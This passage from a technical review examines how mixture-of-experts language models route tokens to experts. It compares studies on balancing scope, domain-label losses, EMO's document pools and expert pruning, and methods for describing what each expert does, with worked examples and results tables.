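$$\text{utilisation} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \min\!\left(f_i, \frac{1}{N}\right)$$

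Four experts with shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 would score 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8, and equal shares would score 1.

When the scope was a single sequence, purity fell almost linearly as expert use became more even. Weakening the penalty made the experts purer but left some of them rarely used. With wider scopes, the same model could score well on both purity and even use. The scope mattered much more than which of four balancing methods was used, and the pattern held with seven languages instead of eight and with 40 experts instead of 32.

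Some systems cap the number of tokens an expert may process on each device and skip the excess, which can cancel this benefit. Under strict caps, purity fell, and strong balancing over a narrow scope gave the best validation loss because the harm from skipping tokens outweighed the benefit of specialisation.

The testbed also includes a router that Falke and colleagues partly fixed by hand. It restricts some tokens to the four experts reserved for their language and lets the model route the rest freely. They chose which tokens to restrict by ranking them on how confidently their classifier could identify the language from each token alone. Restricting about half of the tokens gave the best loss, better than any fully learned router, while restricting all of them gave the worst.

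"Everything in Korean" is about as clear as an expert's role can be, yet dividing experts strictly by language gave the worst predictions. The likely reason is that digits, punctuation and many names work much the same way in every language, and a strict division makes each group of experts learn them again. The best arrangement gives an expert a clear role for tokens that identify a language and leaves its role for other tokens open. A reader who knew which expert handled Korean still couldn't say which expert would process the number 7 in a Korean article. Purity doesn't capture this uncertainty, because Falke and colleagues compute it only on the clear-cut tokens.

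Languages in different scripts are also a very easy test, because most tokens belong to one script and a router could score well by recognising the token itself, without using context. Separating cardiology from contract law, which share most of their words, is much harder. Purity also varied with depth. In an eight-layer version with experts in half the layers, it was low in the first expert layer, whatever the balancing setting, and very high in the last.

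Falke and colleagues then trained a model with 9.6 billion parameters on an ordinary mixture of text. Widening the scope from 4 to 64 sequences lowered the loss, even though the experts were used just as evenly. The improvement was largest on specialised text such as scientific papers and mathematics. They take this as a sign of better specialisation, which is probably right, but they infer it from the loss rather than from which experts received the tokens.

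### Training with domain labels

Developers can also assign experts to domains themselves. In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) gave each domain in their training data its own expert in every layer. They used each document's domain label to choose the expert, so they knew each expert's domain in advance, and developers could add or remove a domain by adding or removing its experts. But knowing which texts an expert trained on doesn't show what it learned from them.

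*Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models*, by Jiaang Li, Haibin Chen and colleagues, uses labels more gently. The router stays free to choose, but an added loss rewards high Jensen-Shannon divergence between the domains' average routing probabilities. The loss is the mean, over all pairs of domains, of the divergence's negative logarithm:

$$L_{\text{ED}} = \frac{1}{\text{number of pairs}}\sum_{c<c'} -\log\big(\text{JSD}(\bar p_c,\,\bar p_{c'}) + \epsilon\big)$$

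where $\bar p_c$ is the average for domain $c$ and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents the logarithm of zero. The logarithm makes the loss push hardest on domains that the router barely distinguishes. For router B, the divergence is 0.37 nats and the loss is 1.0. For router A, which separates code from medicine only slightly, the divergence is 0.013 nats and the loss is 4.4. Complete separation gives a loss of 0.37.

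Li and colleagues explain the effect by dividing routing diversity, which is how much the router's choices vary from token to token, into variation between domain averages and variation within each domain. Load balancing raises total diversity regardless of which kind of variation increases, while the new loss shifts diversity towards differences between domains.

The same division shows that domain labels would leave most of the diversity of a decisive and balanced router unexplained. The largest model has 96 experts per layer, so such a router could have up to log₂ 96 = 6.6 bits of total diversity. The three domains make up 40, 40 and 20 per cent of the data, so differences between them can account for at most 1.5 bits. The rest is variation within domains, which the loss does not determine.

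They trained models of 3, 8 and 15 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of English web text, Chinese educational text and mathematics. One version used these three sources as labels. Another used 49 labels, made up of 24 topics in English, the same number in Chinese, and mathematics. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks was:

| Total parameters | No domain loss | 3 labels | 49 labels |
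|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 34.13 | 33.98 | 34.91 |
| 8 billion | 35.10 | 35.54 | 35.77 |
| 15 billion | 35.59 | 36.34 | 36.65 |

The overall gains are about a point at most. In the largest model, most of the improvement with 49 labels comes from one set of difficult science questions, on which accuracy rose from 29.8 to 33.6 per cent. The MMLU score did not change. Language-modelling loss also fell in the runs that Li and colleagues plot, and training was only about 2 per cent slower. Domain labels therefore seem to do no harm, and finer labels seem to work better than coarse ones.

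To test specialisation, they shuffled the rows of the router matrix in one layer at a time, so that each expert received another expert's tokens. Perplexity generally rose more in the models trained with the domain loss, above all in layer 4 of the 49-label model. This is good evidence that the experts were not interchangeable, but it doesn't show that they specialised by domain, because swapping an expert for punctuation with one for verbs would also raise perplexity.

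### Testing a model on its own training labels

Li and colleagues' evidence about domains comes from heat maps of the average routing probabilities for 1,000 new texts from each of the three training sources. In layers such as layer 4, the experts used for English, Chinese and mathematics differed much more in the model trained with 49 labels than in the ordinary model.

The loss rewarded the model for routing English and Chinese differently, so the model would probably learn to do so, and finding that it does confirms that the optimisation worked. Testing on new texts helps only partly. It shows that the router can detect the labels in unseen text, which it could not do if the labels were arbitrary, such as odd and even document numbers. But the heat maps would look just as good for any other detectable label. A loss that rewarded different routing for texts with and without semicolons would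 also produce distinct heat maps, but they would not be evidence that the model had become easier to understand.

Researchers could use independent labels to test whether the grouping extends to categories that played no part in the loss. The three-label model's loss never distinguished medicine from sport within English, so they could measure how well the choice of expert predicts those topics and compare the result with the ordinary model. Better prediction would suggest that pushing sources apart had helped the router to organise text more generally. Prediction could also get worse, since the loss rewards diversity between the three sources and could reduce the diversity within them.

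### A shared pool for each document

Labels cost money, and people disagree about where one domain stops and another begins. Ryan Wang and colleagues avoid them in *EMO* by relying on the fact that most documents stay on one subject. During training, each layer sets and applies a document's shared pool as follows:

1. The router computes its usual probabilities for every token in the document.
2. It averages these probabilities over the document.
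3. The $d$ experts with the highest averages form the document's pool.
4. The router sets the probabilities of all other experts to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one.
5. Each token goes to its top experts within the pool.

For example, take a document of three tokens, a layer of four experts, a pool of two and one expert per token:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
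| Token 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Token 2 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Token 3 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Experts 1 and 2 form the pool. Token 3 would have gone to expert 4, but the router can now choose only between experts 1 and 2. Their probabilities of 0.25 and 0.15 rescale to 0.625 and 0.375, so the token goes to expert 1. Over many documents, experts 1 and 2 are trained on everything in this kind of document, including punctuation and articles such as "the".

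The pool size varies randomly between documents, from 8 experts to all 127 that the router can choose. In short training runs with a fixed pool size of 32, the model scored 36.6 per cent on MMLU when it kept 32 experts and 33.6 per cent with all of them. With random sizes, it scored higher in both cases, at 37.0 and 38.1 per cent.

Balancing scope matters here too, because a narrow penalty pushes the router to spread each document over all experts, while the pool confines each document to some of them. This conflict made training unstable, so Ryan Wang and colleagues used the wide balancing of Qiu and colleagues, which requires only that the documents together use all the experts.

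EMO has 14 billion parameters, of which each token uses about one billion. It was trained on one trillion tokens, plus a final 50 billion at a falling learning rate. A standard model with the same design was trained on the same data, which makes this one of the better-controlled comparisons in the field. The standard model seems to have used wide balancing too, because the EMO paper lists narrow balancing among the outdated features of OLMoE, the older model on which both designs are based. If so, any difference between the two models comes from the pool, not the balancing scope.

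The pool has a small cost when the whole model is in use:

| Benchmark | Standard model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers (Gen5) | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.9 | 12.0 |

EMO scores lower than the standard model on four of the five evaluations, so Ryan Wang and colleagues are a little generous in saying that it matches. The difference on GSM8K is about 25 of 1,319 questions and could be chance, but models trained on 130 billion tokens show a similar gap on Gen5 (49.2 against 51.0), so some of the shortfall is probably real.

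### Topics instead of word types

To see what the two models sort tokens by, Ryan Wang and colleagues took the first 100 tokens from each of 12,000 training documents. They statistically simplified each token's routing probabilities and used the results to group the tokens into 32 clusters.

The standard model's clusters had names such as "prepositions", "proper names" and "definite articles", while EMO's had names such as "US politics & elections" and "health, medical & wellness". In an example from Ryan Wang and colleagues' announcement, nearly all the tokens in a health article fall into EMO's health cluster. In the standard model, the largest share of the article's tokens falls into a cluster for possessives and definite articles, along with tokens from any other text that uses "the" or "your".

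If the standard model did use wide balancing, this is an important result about balancing scope. Loosening the penalty allowed the router to sort by topic, but it still sorted mainly by word type. This doesn't contradict Qiu and colleagues, because such a router can still favour certain experts for mathematics.

An obvious worry is that the pool itself produced EMO's clusters. If it had been active during the analysis, tokens from one document would have shared experts by force in every layer, and this would have shaped the hidden states that later routers read. It appears to have been off. The announcement describes the restriction as applying during training. According to the documentation that Ryan Wang and colleagues published with their code, the analysis runs the released models and saves the routers' raw scores. Hugging Face's *modeling_emo.py*, the file that runs the released EMO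 model, picks the top experts from the full set and contains no step that forms a pool. The paper doesn't state this directly, but the three sources together make it fairly safe to conclude that the clusters reflect a habit that the router learned. (A model that is writing a document could not compute this pool anyway, because the average includes tokens that it hasn't written yet.)

Part of the result is still circular, because training required the tokens of a document to share experts, which makes them tend to fall into one cluster. The overlap in experts between different health articles is more interesting, because training did not require it. The theory of linear routers would also predict this overlap, since documents on one subject should have similar average hidden states and therefore similar pools of experts.

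A comparison with independent labels supports this. Ryan Wang and colleagues used WebOrganizer, a collection of web pages sorted into 24 topics. EMO's training did not use these topics, so they are a fair test for it. The same test would be circular for Li and colleagues' model, because they built their 49 labels with the same kind of topic classifier. Wang and colleagues averaged the routing probabilities for each topic and computed the cosine similarity between every pair of topics. Most pairs scored above 0.6 in the standard model and below 0.4 in EMO, especially in later layers. For comparison, two topics that each spread evenly over a random half of the experts would score about 0.5, and over a random quarter about 0.25.

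The paper describes the sample as 20 million documents, but the code's documentation gives 20 million tokens, spread evenly over the topics. Even 20 million tokens is enough to estimate 24 averages. The evidence is weaker for the claim that EMO's similarities match human intuition, with related topics closer together, because it comes from looking at heat maps, not from a comparison with people's ratings of how related the topics are.

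### What a reader can and cannot read from EMO

The analysis clusters tokens rather than experts. *MoE Router Clustering Pipeline*, the guide to the analysis code, shows that each token's description covers the experts in all layers. "Health" therefore names a pattern across the whole network, and the analysis doesn't assign a role to any single expert.

A group of experts can have a clear role even when its individual members do not. If a layer has four experts and each of six topics uses a different pair, the pair identifies the topic. But each expert belongs to three pairs, so knowing that one expert was used only narrows the topic to three. EMO's training makes such sharing unavoidable, because an average pool contains about 67 of the 127 experts, and any two pools of that size must have at least 7 in common.

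For some uses, it is enough to know which group of experts handles a domain. Ryan Wang and colleagues suggest that a developer could look more closely when a model answers a mathematics question with experts it normally uses for creative writing, or could switch off the gambling experts in an application for children. They did not test either idea.

Claude Code, a language-model agent, wrote the cluster names. According to the guide, it had access to samples of each cluster's tokens in context, along with the tokens that were most frequent or most over-represented. A name based on such a sample can sound right but describe only part of the cluster. Nobody checked whether a reader who knew the names could predict where new tokens would go.

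The standard model's names are at least as clear as EMO's. "Prepositions" is short and precise, and it is easier to check than "health, medical & wellness". The pool clearly changed what the router sorts by, from word types to subjects that people care more about, but whether it made the routing easier to describe is less clear.

EMO also has a cluster for the first token of each document, where the model has no context. In most cases, the routing settles from the second token into a pattern that often lasts for the rest of the document, which makes later routing predictable from the first few tokens. But one or two words often don't reveal a topic, so the pattern must sometimes form before the topic is clear, and the early routing is not a reliable sign of what the document is about.

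### Keeping only a domain's experts

The strongest evidence for EMO's groups comes from removing experts. For each subject, such as physics or law, Ryan Wang and colleagues ran example questions through the model, ranked the experts in each layer by average routing probability, and deleted all but the top ones. They then tested the reduced model on other questions from the same subject.

Across the subjects in MMLU and MMLU-Pro, EMO lost about 1 point of accuracy with 25 per cent of its experts and about 3 points with 12.5 per cent. The standard model lost about 10 and 15 points respectively. On MMLU alone, EMO's accuracy fell from 42.8 per cent with all its experts to 41.4 with a quarter of them (32) and 39.9 with an eighth (16). Guessing gives 25 per cent, so with 16 experts EMO kept more than four fifths of its advantage over guessing. A 15-point loss would take the standard model most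 of the way down to guessing.

A single example question, preceded by a few solved ones, was enough to choose a good set of experts for EMO. Random sets quickly fell to the level of guessing as they got smaller, so spare capacity in EMO doesn't explain the result. A more elaborate selection method helped the standard model when it kept many experts, but the model still performed poorly when it kept few.

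EMO's small sets did worse than small models trained from scratch at the same size in one category, the miscellaneous questions that MMLU and MMLU-Pro each label "other". Ryan Wang and colleagues leave this category out of their averages because it isn't a single domain, so the headline losses apply only to questions that fit a subject. The exclusion is reasonable, and the poor result is what one would expect if abilities sit in separate groups of experts.

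Training with the pool from the start worked better than adding it later. EMO, which used the pool from the start, scored 41.4 per cent on MMLU with 32 experts and 39.9 with 16. The finished standard model, with the pool applied only in the final 50 billion tokens, scored 38.8 and 35.4, which is probably still much better than the standard model without the pool. A developer could therefore give an existing model some of this structure without retraining it from scratch.

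The removal test shows that the experts a subject uses most, together with the attention layers and the shared expert, are nearly enough for that subject, but not that those experts are particular to it. If some experts were useful for exam questions of every kind, a set chosen for health might do almost as well on law. Random sets would still fail because they would miss those experts. The low similarity between topics in WebOrganizer makes this less likely, but the direct test would be to keep only the health experts and measure how much accuracy falls on law questions.

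## Tests of whether an expert's role can be put into words

Researchers use two kinds of test to find out whether an expert's role can be put into words. In the first, a judge rates how coherent a selection of the expert's inputs seems. In the second, a reader uses a written description of the expert to predict when the router will select it.

### Rating a list and predicting a choice

A list of an expert's most over-represented inputs can easily look coherent while describing little of what the expert processes. Suppose an expert processes 1,000 tokens, of which 50 are names of months and the other 950 are a mixture of verbs, numbers and word fragments. Because month names are rare in ordinary text, the list might read "March, September, July". A judge would rate it highly, but a reader who expected only months would miss 95 per cent of the expert's inputs. The reader might also wrongly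 assume that only this expert handles months, when three others in the layer might handle them too.

Both errors lower the score in a prediction test. Precision, $P$, is the share of the reader's "yes" answers that are right. Recall, $R$, is the share of the expert's real inputs that the reader finds. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

In the months example, recall is 0.05, so F1 is below 0.10 even if every "yes" is right. This makes prediction the stricter test. (The names of EMO's clusters are closer to the first design.)

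An F1 score also depends on the share of positive examples, meaning passages in which the router really did select the expert. A reader who always answers "yes" has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to that share, $\pi$, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

This gives 0.67 when half of the examples are positive and 0.26 when 15 per cent are. The share of positives also affects competent readers' scores. Given the same description, someone who recognises 80 per cent of the positives and wrongly accepts 20 per cent of the negatives scores 0.80 when half of the examples are positive and 0.55 when 15 per cent are.

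### Two routers and three judges

Ternovtsii and Bilak used ratings to compare their cosine router with an ordinary linear one. They call the cosine router's learned vector for each expert a semantic anchor, $a_i$, and calculate the scores as follows:

$$s_i = \tau\,\frac{x \cdot a_i}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert a_i\rVert}$$

The learned number $\tau$ controls how strongly the router favours the anchors with the highest cosines. For the hidden state (1, 2) from the earlier example, an anchor at (0, 1) has a cosine of 0.89 and one at (1, 0) has a cosine of 0.45. With $\tau = 10$, the scores are 8.9 and 4.5. Making an anchor longer doesn't change its score, whereas a longer row in a linear router would give larger scores.

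Ternovtsii and Bilak see the main benefit as being able to trace a routing decision to the similarity between a token and an anchor. The advantage over a linear router seems small, because a linear score is also the dot product of the hidden state and one learned vector, and can be traced in the same way. An anchor is also a list of 512 unlabelled numbers, so a person still has to infer its meaning from the tokens routed to it.

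The comparison itself was well controlled. Each model had four layers of 256 experts and trained on 103 million tokens of Wikipedia text. Both kinds of router used the same training recipe:

- The router chose one expert per token for the first two passes through the data, and four from the third pass on.
- A "bandpass" loss penalised experts whose average probability fell below 0.05 per cent or rose above 0.40 per cent. An even share would be 0.39 per cent.
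- Padding, the filler that brings short texts up to a fixed length, did not count towards the balance.

A second pair of models started with two experts per token instead of one. Ternovtsii and Bilak trained all four versions with three random seeds each:

| Router | Experts per token | Perplexity | Internal cohesion | External purity | Vocabulary entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1, then 4 | 12.45 | 0.250 | 0.361 | 0.366 |
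| Cosine | 1, then 4 | 12.57 | 0.232 | 0.362 | 0.330 |
| Linear | 2, then 4 | 12.57 | 0.240 | 0.325 | 0.416 |
| Cosine | 2, then 4 | 12.52 | 0.219 | 0.326 | 0.384 |

Internal cohesion and external purity both measure how similar an expert's top 20 tokens are to each other, according to a separate text-embedding model. The paper defines the two scores in almost the same words, so it is unclear why their values differ. The type of router made very little difference to either score, and a single run on general web text gave the same result.

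Three language models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6) then each rated all 2,041 working experts across one linear and one cosine model. For each expert, they received the ten tokens most over-represented among its inputs and rated the tokens' coherence from 1 to 10. The experts appeared in random order, and the judges were not told which model each expert came from.

The cosine model's average ratings were 7.3, 6.9 and 6.0, and the linear model's were 7.2, 6.7 and 5.8. None of these differences was statistically significant. In smaller samples from the other two seeds, with lists of 50 tokens, the judges disagreed on which router was better. Each judge was consistent, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.93 between its first and second rounds of ratings. But Gemini's average was more than a point above Claude's, so the meaning of a 7 depends on which judge gave it.

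The ratings are more useful as a check on the automatic measures. Internal cohesion hardly correlated with them (−0.05 to −0.14, depending on the judge), and more cohesive experts were rated slightly lower, not higher as expected. Vocabulary entropy did somewhat better, at −0.13 to −0.35. Experts with narrower vocabularies tended to be rated as more coherent, but the strongest of these correlations explains only 12 per cent of the variation in ratings.

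The kinds of role the judges found suggest one reason for the mismatch. The judges classed 44 to 54 per cent of experts as syntactic, meaning that these specialised in things like punctuation, suffixes and function words. They classed 18 to 37 per cent as semantic and the rest as mixed. A judge who knows grammar will find a list of suffixes coherent, but there is little reason to expect a model built to compare the meanings of sentences to place "-ing" near "-ed". The cohesion score was also computed on a different list of tokens from the one the judges saw, which may explain part of the mismatch. Either way, a regulariser could raise embedding-based cohesion without making the experts look more coherent to a reader.

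A high rating also does not make routing predictable. Ternovtsii and Bilak show how the first layer of one cosine model routed the sentence "The film was released in December 1995 and received positive reviews." The token "film" went mainly to an expert whose top tokens include "film" and "movie", and "December" went to an expert for month names. But "positive" went first to an expert whose top tokens are "is", "Bell" and "Mah", and then to the month expert, while "reviews" went first to an expert for "-", "und" and "%". A reader could use the experts' top tokens to predict the routing of "film" and "December", but not of "positive" or "reviews".

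### Does the recipe explain the specialisation?

Ternovtsii and Bilak conclude that the training recipe drives specialisation and the routing function does not. Their matched comparison supports the claim about the routing function, but it cannot show that the recipe drives specialisation, because both routers were trained with the same recipe.

Comparing the recipe models with one trained without the recipe would show whether the recipe makes a difference. The only model that might serve is "Vanilla StdMoE", which appears in one table, but Ternovtsii and Bilak don't explain how they trained it. Its vocabulary entropy is 0.380, in the middle of the range for the four recipe models. If it was trained without the recipe, the recipe made no clear difference to this measure. Ternovtsii and Bilak also compared the bandpass loss with an older balancing loss, but they report only perplexity and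 the number of unused experts for those runs.

The number of experts per token at the start does seem to matter. Models that began with one ended up with narrower vocabularies and higher external purity than models that began with two, whichever router they used. This fits the idea that an expert used alone has to become useful for its own tokens before it is used with others. The judges compared only models that began with one expert, so there is no evidence yet that readers would notice the difference.

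### Building a description from features

Lasy and colleagues used the stricter design. They assumed that an expert may handle several unrelated kinds of input, in which case its most common or strongest inputs could all be of one kind. Their method, RouterInterp, therefore first breaks the hidden state into smaller pieces.

The tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that researchers train on the hidden states of a finished model. It converts each hidden state into a long list of feature strengths, keeps only the largest few, and tries to rebuild the hidden state from them:

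$$x \approx b + \sum_f z_f\, d_f$$

Here $z_f$ is the strength of feature $f$, $d_f$ is its direction and $b$ is a constant. For OLMoE, the autoencoder has 32,768 features and keeps 32 active per token. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, it has 131,072 features and keeps 64 or 128 active. Because so few can be active at once, many features each represent one recognisable thing, such as words for injuries.

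Features suit the study of routers because a linear router's score for a sum of features is the sum of its scores for each one. RouterInterp uses this as follows:

1. It measures how close an expert is to being selected. The margin is the expert's score minus the score it has to beat, which is the $k$-th highest among the other experts. In the four-expert example, the scores were 2, 1, 0.1 and −1 and the router chose two experts. Expert 2 therefore had to beat 0.1, and its margin was 0.9.
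2. It divides the margin among the active features. Suppose the hidden state (1, 2) contains one unit of a feature with direction (1, 0) and two units of a feature with direction (0, 1). Expert 2's row minus its rival's row is (1, 0) − (0.5, −0.2) = (0.5, 0.2). The first feature then contributes 0.5 to the margin and the second contributes 0.4. (In real models, Lasy and colleagues estimate the contributions from gradients.)
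3. It picks the 45 features whose positive contributions are most specific to tokens that the router sends to the expert. Each feature can belong to only one expert.
4. For each feature, it collects passages in which the feature is active and the router selects the expert, and others in which the feature is active but the router does not.
5. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, reads these passages and writes a single description of when the router selects the expert.
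6. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, uses the description to judge 100 new passages with some tokens highlighted. In 15 of them, the highlighted tokens went to the expert. In the other 85, no token did, and the highlights are random.

Before scoring any descriptions, Lasy and colleagues used the features to test whether experts have one domain or several. They wrote a short explanation of each feature, grouped the explanations by meaning into about 50 clusters, and counted how many clusters each expert's 20 most predictive features covered. In the deepest layer they tested, the average was 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. An expert with one domain should cover 1 cluster, and 20 features chosen at random would cover about 16.6.

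This is good evidence against the simplest view, that each expert handles one domain, but neither reference point is entirely fair. A broad domain such as medicine could easily span several of the 50 clusters, so a single-domain expert need not score 1. The figure of 16.6 assumes clusters of equal size. If five of the clusters contained 60 per cent of the features, a random choice would cover only about 12, and the experts would be barely more coherent than chance. Shuffling the real features among the experts would have given a better baseline. The clusters also depend on the embedding model that Ternovtsii and Bilak used for their cohesion scores, although it should work better on full explanations than on single tokens.

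### How well the descriptions predict routing

RouterInterp had the highest explanation scores in every layer for which Lasy and colleagues compared it with other methods. They tested some of the alternatives on gpt-oss-20b only:

| Basis for the prediction | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "yes" | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| The 100 tokens that most often go to the expert | 0.30 | 0.34 |
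| A language model's summary of common token pairs | 0.42 | |
| A language model's summary of passages with high router scores | 0.42 | |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The word lists score barely higher than a reader who always answers "yes". On gpt-oss-20b, more than half of the improvement over the word lists comes from having a language model generalise from examples, and the features add the last 0.07 or so. Summaries based on token pairs are too narrow and miss many positives, while those based on whole passages are too vague and accept many negatives. This difference gives some support to the superposed hypothesis. Only the features improved both precision and recall.

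A score of 0.49 is still modest. On gpt-oss-20b, in the version with 64 features per token, average precision was 0.47 and recall was 0.64. Out of 100 passages, the reader would find nine or ten of the 15 positives and wrongly flag about eleven others.

The descriptions also tend to be lists. One for an expert in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b covers injury words such as "bruised", the endings of brand names, electronic parts such as diodes, and "technical and structured writing", which includes code, mathematics, legal citations and medical terms, along with their punctuation. "Diode" is a specific prediction, but the technical-writing item covers so much text that it hardly narrows anything down. Going from 25 to 45 features added about 90 tokens to the average description and 0.03 to the explanation score, so a higher score can come from a description that is harder for a person to remember.

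The test is also easier than predicting routing in ordinary text, because its negatives come from unusual passages in which no token goes to the expert. An expert in either model receives about an eighth of all tokens. If the router chose independently for each token, only 1.4 per cent of 32-token passages would avoid a given expert. Real routing is more clustered, but the negatives probably still differ from the positives in obvious ways. In ordinary text, a reader would often have to explain why one word in a sentence went to the expert and the next did not.

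To check the automatic scorer, two people judged 150 of the examples it had scored. The scorer agreed with them 86 per cent of the time and they agreed with each other 81 per cent of the time, so the scorer is a reasonable substitute for a person. The descriptions leave a good deal to interpretation, since two people with the same description disagreed about roughly one passage in five. Lasy and colleagues do not report how often the people predicted the routing correctly.

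Some information about routing gets lost between the features and the written descriptions. A simple classifier using the active features directly predicted routing in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b with an F1 of 0.73, while the descriptions scored 0.46. This comparison is only rough, since the descriptions did better than the classifier in layer 16 (0.52 against 0.44), which suggests that the two tests weren't equally hard. The classifier's results are clearer evidence that no single feature comes close to determining the router's choice. In layer 20, its F1 rose from 0.28 with one active feature per token to 0.79 with 128.

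These scores cannot show whether regularisation helps. OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b differ in size, training data and design, and OLMoE's autoencoders also reconstruct its hidden states more accurately. Any of these could explain why OLMoE scored higher.

### Why another set of labels scored above 0.8

Herbst and colleagues report much better results. They labelled every expert in eight layers of OLMoE and in three layers each of two larger models, ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, and most labels had an F1 above 0.8. Both teams studied OLMoE, so the difference in results must come largely from the method.

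To find an expert's characteristic inputs, Herbst and colleagues ran two million tokens through each model in 32-token passages. They ranked the passages by the expert's largest contribution to any one token, measured as the router weight times the length of the expert's output, and kept the top 40. They gave Gemini 3 Flash 20 of these, along with the words that the expert's output most strongly promoted, and it wrote a label of 3 to 12 words. The same model then judged 10 more of the top 40, mixed with 10 passages in which other experts had been active.

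This test is easier than RouterInterp's in three ways. Half of its examples are positive, so always answering "yes" scores 0.67. All the positives come from the expert's 40 strongest passages, although an average OLMoE expert processes about 250,000 of the two million tokens. The scorer only had to decide whether the highlighted tokens fitted the label, whereas RouterInterp's scorer was told to reject matches based only on a shared word or topic.

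Lasy and colleagues ran this labelling method through their own test. It scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.305 on OLMoE, where even the word lists did better. For 19 per cent of OLMoE's experts, the label was so narrow that it scored zero. We would expect this if the superposed hypothesis were true, because a label of at most 12 words has little room for several unrelated kinds of input.

The low scores don't prove the labels wrong, though, because Herbst and colleagues were describing what an expert does when it has a strong effect, not which tokens the router sends to it. One OLMoE expert has a label about the rules and characters of role-playing games, with an F1 of 0.82. The router mostly sends it connecting words such as "and", "of" and "into", and the expert then promotes words such as "raid", "spell" and "dungeon". The label describes the expert's output well, but a reader who used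 it to predict routing would look for the game terms and miss the connecting words that come before them.

A wrong explanation can also score highly. Another label, "Proper names and locations from non-Western cultures, especially Asian and African", scored 0.88. When Herbst and colleagues looked more closely, they concluded that the expert detects recurring letter patterns inside words. One of its strong examples is the web address GuruFocus.com. The label fits most of the test passages because those letter patterns are common in transliterated names.

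Low scores came mostly from labels that were too narrow. For one expert, 11 of the 20 passages given to the explainer contained "i.e.", so it wrote a label about abbreviations. But the expert also responded to file paths, web addresses and the beginnings of words such as "jungle" and "Nissan", and the scorer accepted only 3 of the 10 positive passages as matching the label. So one short label sometimes misses most of what an expert responds to, even within its 40 strongest passages.

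Another experiment tested the labels on new text. Gemini wrote 20 short test cases for each of 30 OLMoE experts, using only the expert's label. Each case had a trigger word that should activate the expert and a target word that the expert should make more likely. In most cases, the expert was among the eight largest contributors to the target word. This is strong evidence that the labels are useful, because OLMoE selects only 8 of its 64 experts for each token and an arbitrary expert would usually contribute nothing.

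The control is less convincing. On test cases written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80 per cent of the time, less often than the 87.5 per cent expected if it used all the experts evenly. Herbst and colleagues nonetheless take this result as confirmation that the labels capture real causes. The experiment shows that a person can use a label to write text that activates the expert, but it provides little evidence about the expert's other inputs.

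### Smaller units instead of better-sorted experts

If a layer receives far more kinds of input than it has experts, some experts must handle several kinds, however well the router sorts them. Some researchers have tried to build models from parts that each handle fewer kinds of input.

Evidence from ordinary models gives this idea some support. Of the three models Herbst and colleagues labelled, Qwen3-30B-A3B uses the smallest share of its experts per token, and their labels scored highest on it. They also found that the best single neuron in a mixture-of-experts model detected concepts such as "is a verb" or "is a code comment" better than the best one in a comparable dense model. Part of this advantage may come from the search, because they kept the best result from any component, and Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts while the dense Qwen3-4B has 36 feed-forward networks.

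Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, designed a model called MoE-X on this principle. They treat all the neurons in a layer's experts as one very wide network in which only a few neurons are active at a time. Unlike an ordinary mixture of experts, MoE-X uses ReLU, a function that sets negative activations to zero, so that most neurons in an expert are inactive. They also changed the router to send each token to the experts estimated to have the fewest active neurons. The router calculates this estimate from the average and spread of each expert's input weights, without running the expert. For example, if the estimated activations have an average of −1 and a spread of 1, about 16 per cent of neurons should be active, compared with 50 per cent if the average is 0.

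To test the design, they trained small models to predict the moves in written records of chess games. Chess is useful here because the true position of every piece is known. "Coverage" takes each property of the board, finds the neuron that best detects it, and averages the F1 scores. "Reconstruction" measures how well the neurons together recover the board:

| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
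|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| With the new router only | 0.404 | 0.740 |
| With ReLU experts only | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| MoE-X (both changes) | 0.428 | 0.840 |

The ReLU experts account for nearly all of the improvement in reconstruction over an ordinary mixture of experts. The new router adds about 0.01 at most, and on its own it slightly lowers coverage. This is one of the few cases in which researchers changed a router specifically to make a model interpretable and measured the effect of that change separately.

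On ordinary text, Yang and colleagues had a language model describe 1,000 neurons and then predict from each description which passages would activate the neuron. The smaller MoE-X model did about as well as sparse autoencoder features from GPT-2, a small dense model, and the larger one did better. MoE-X lost little performance compared with an ordinary mixture of experts. Its perplexity was higher, and so worse, in five of eight comparisons and lower in three. On web text, for example, the smaller MoE-X model had a perplexity of 19.4, against 18.4 for the ordinary mixture, and the larger one had 14.8, against 15.4.

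None of this tests experts' roles directly, because the descriptions are of neurons. Lasy and colleagues say that MoE-X makes routing somewhat interpretable by using more experts than is efficient, but the MoE-X models that Yang and colleagues trained have only eight experts per layer. These models get their width from the neurons inside the experts.

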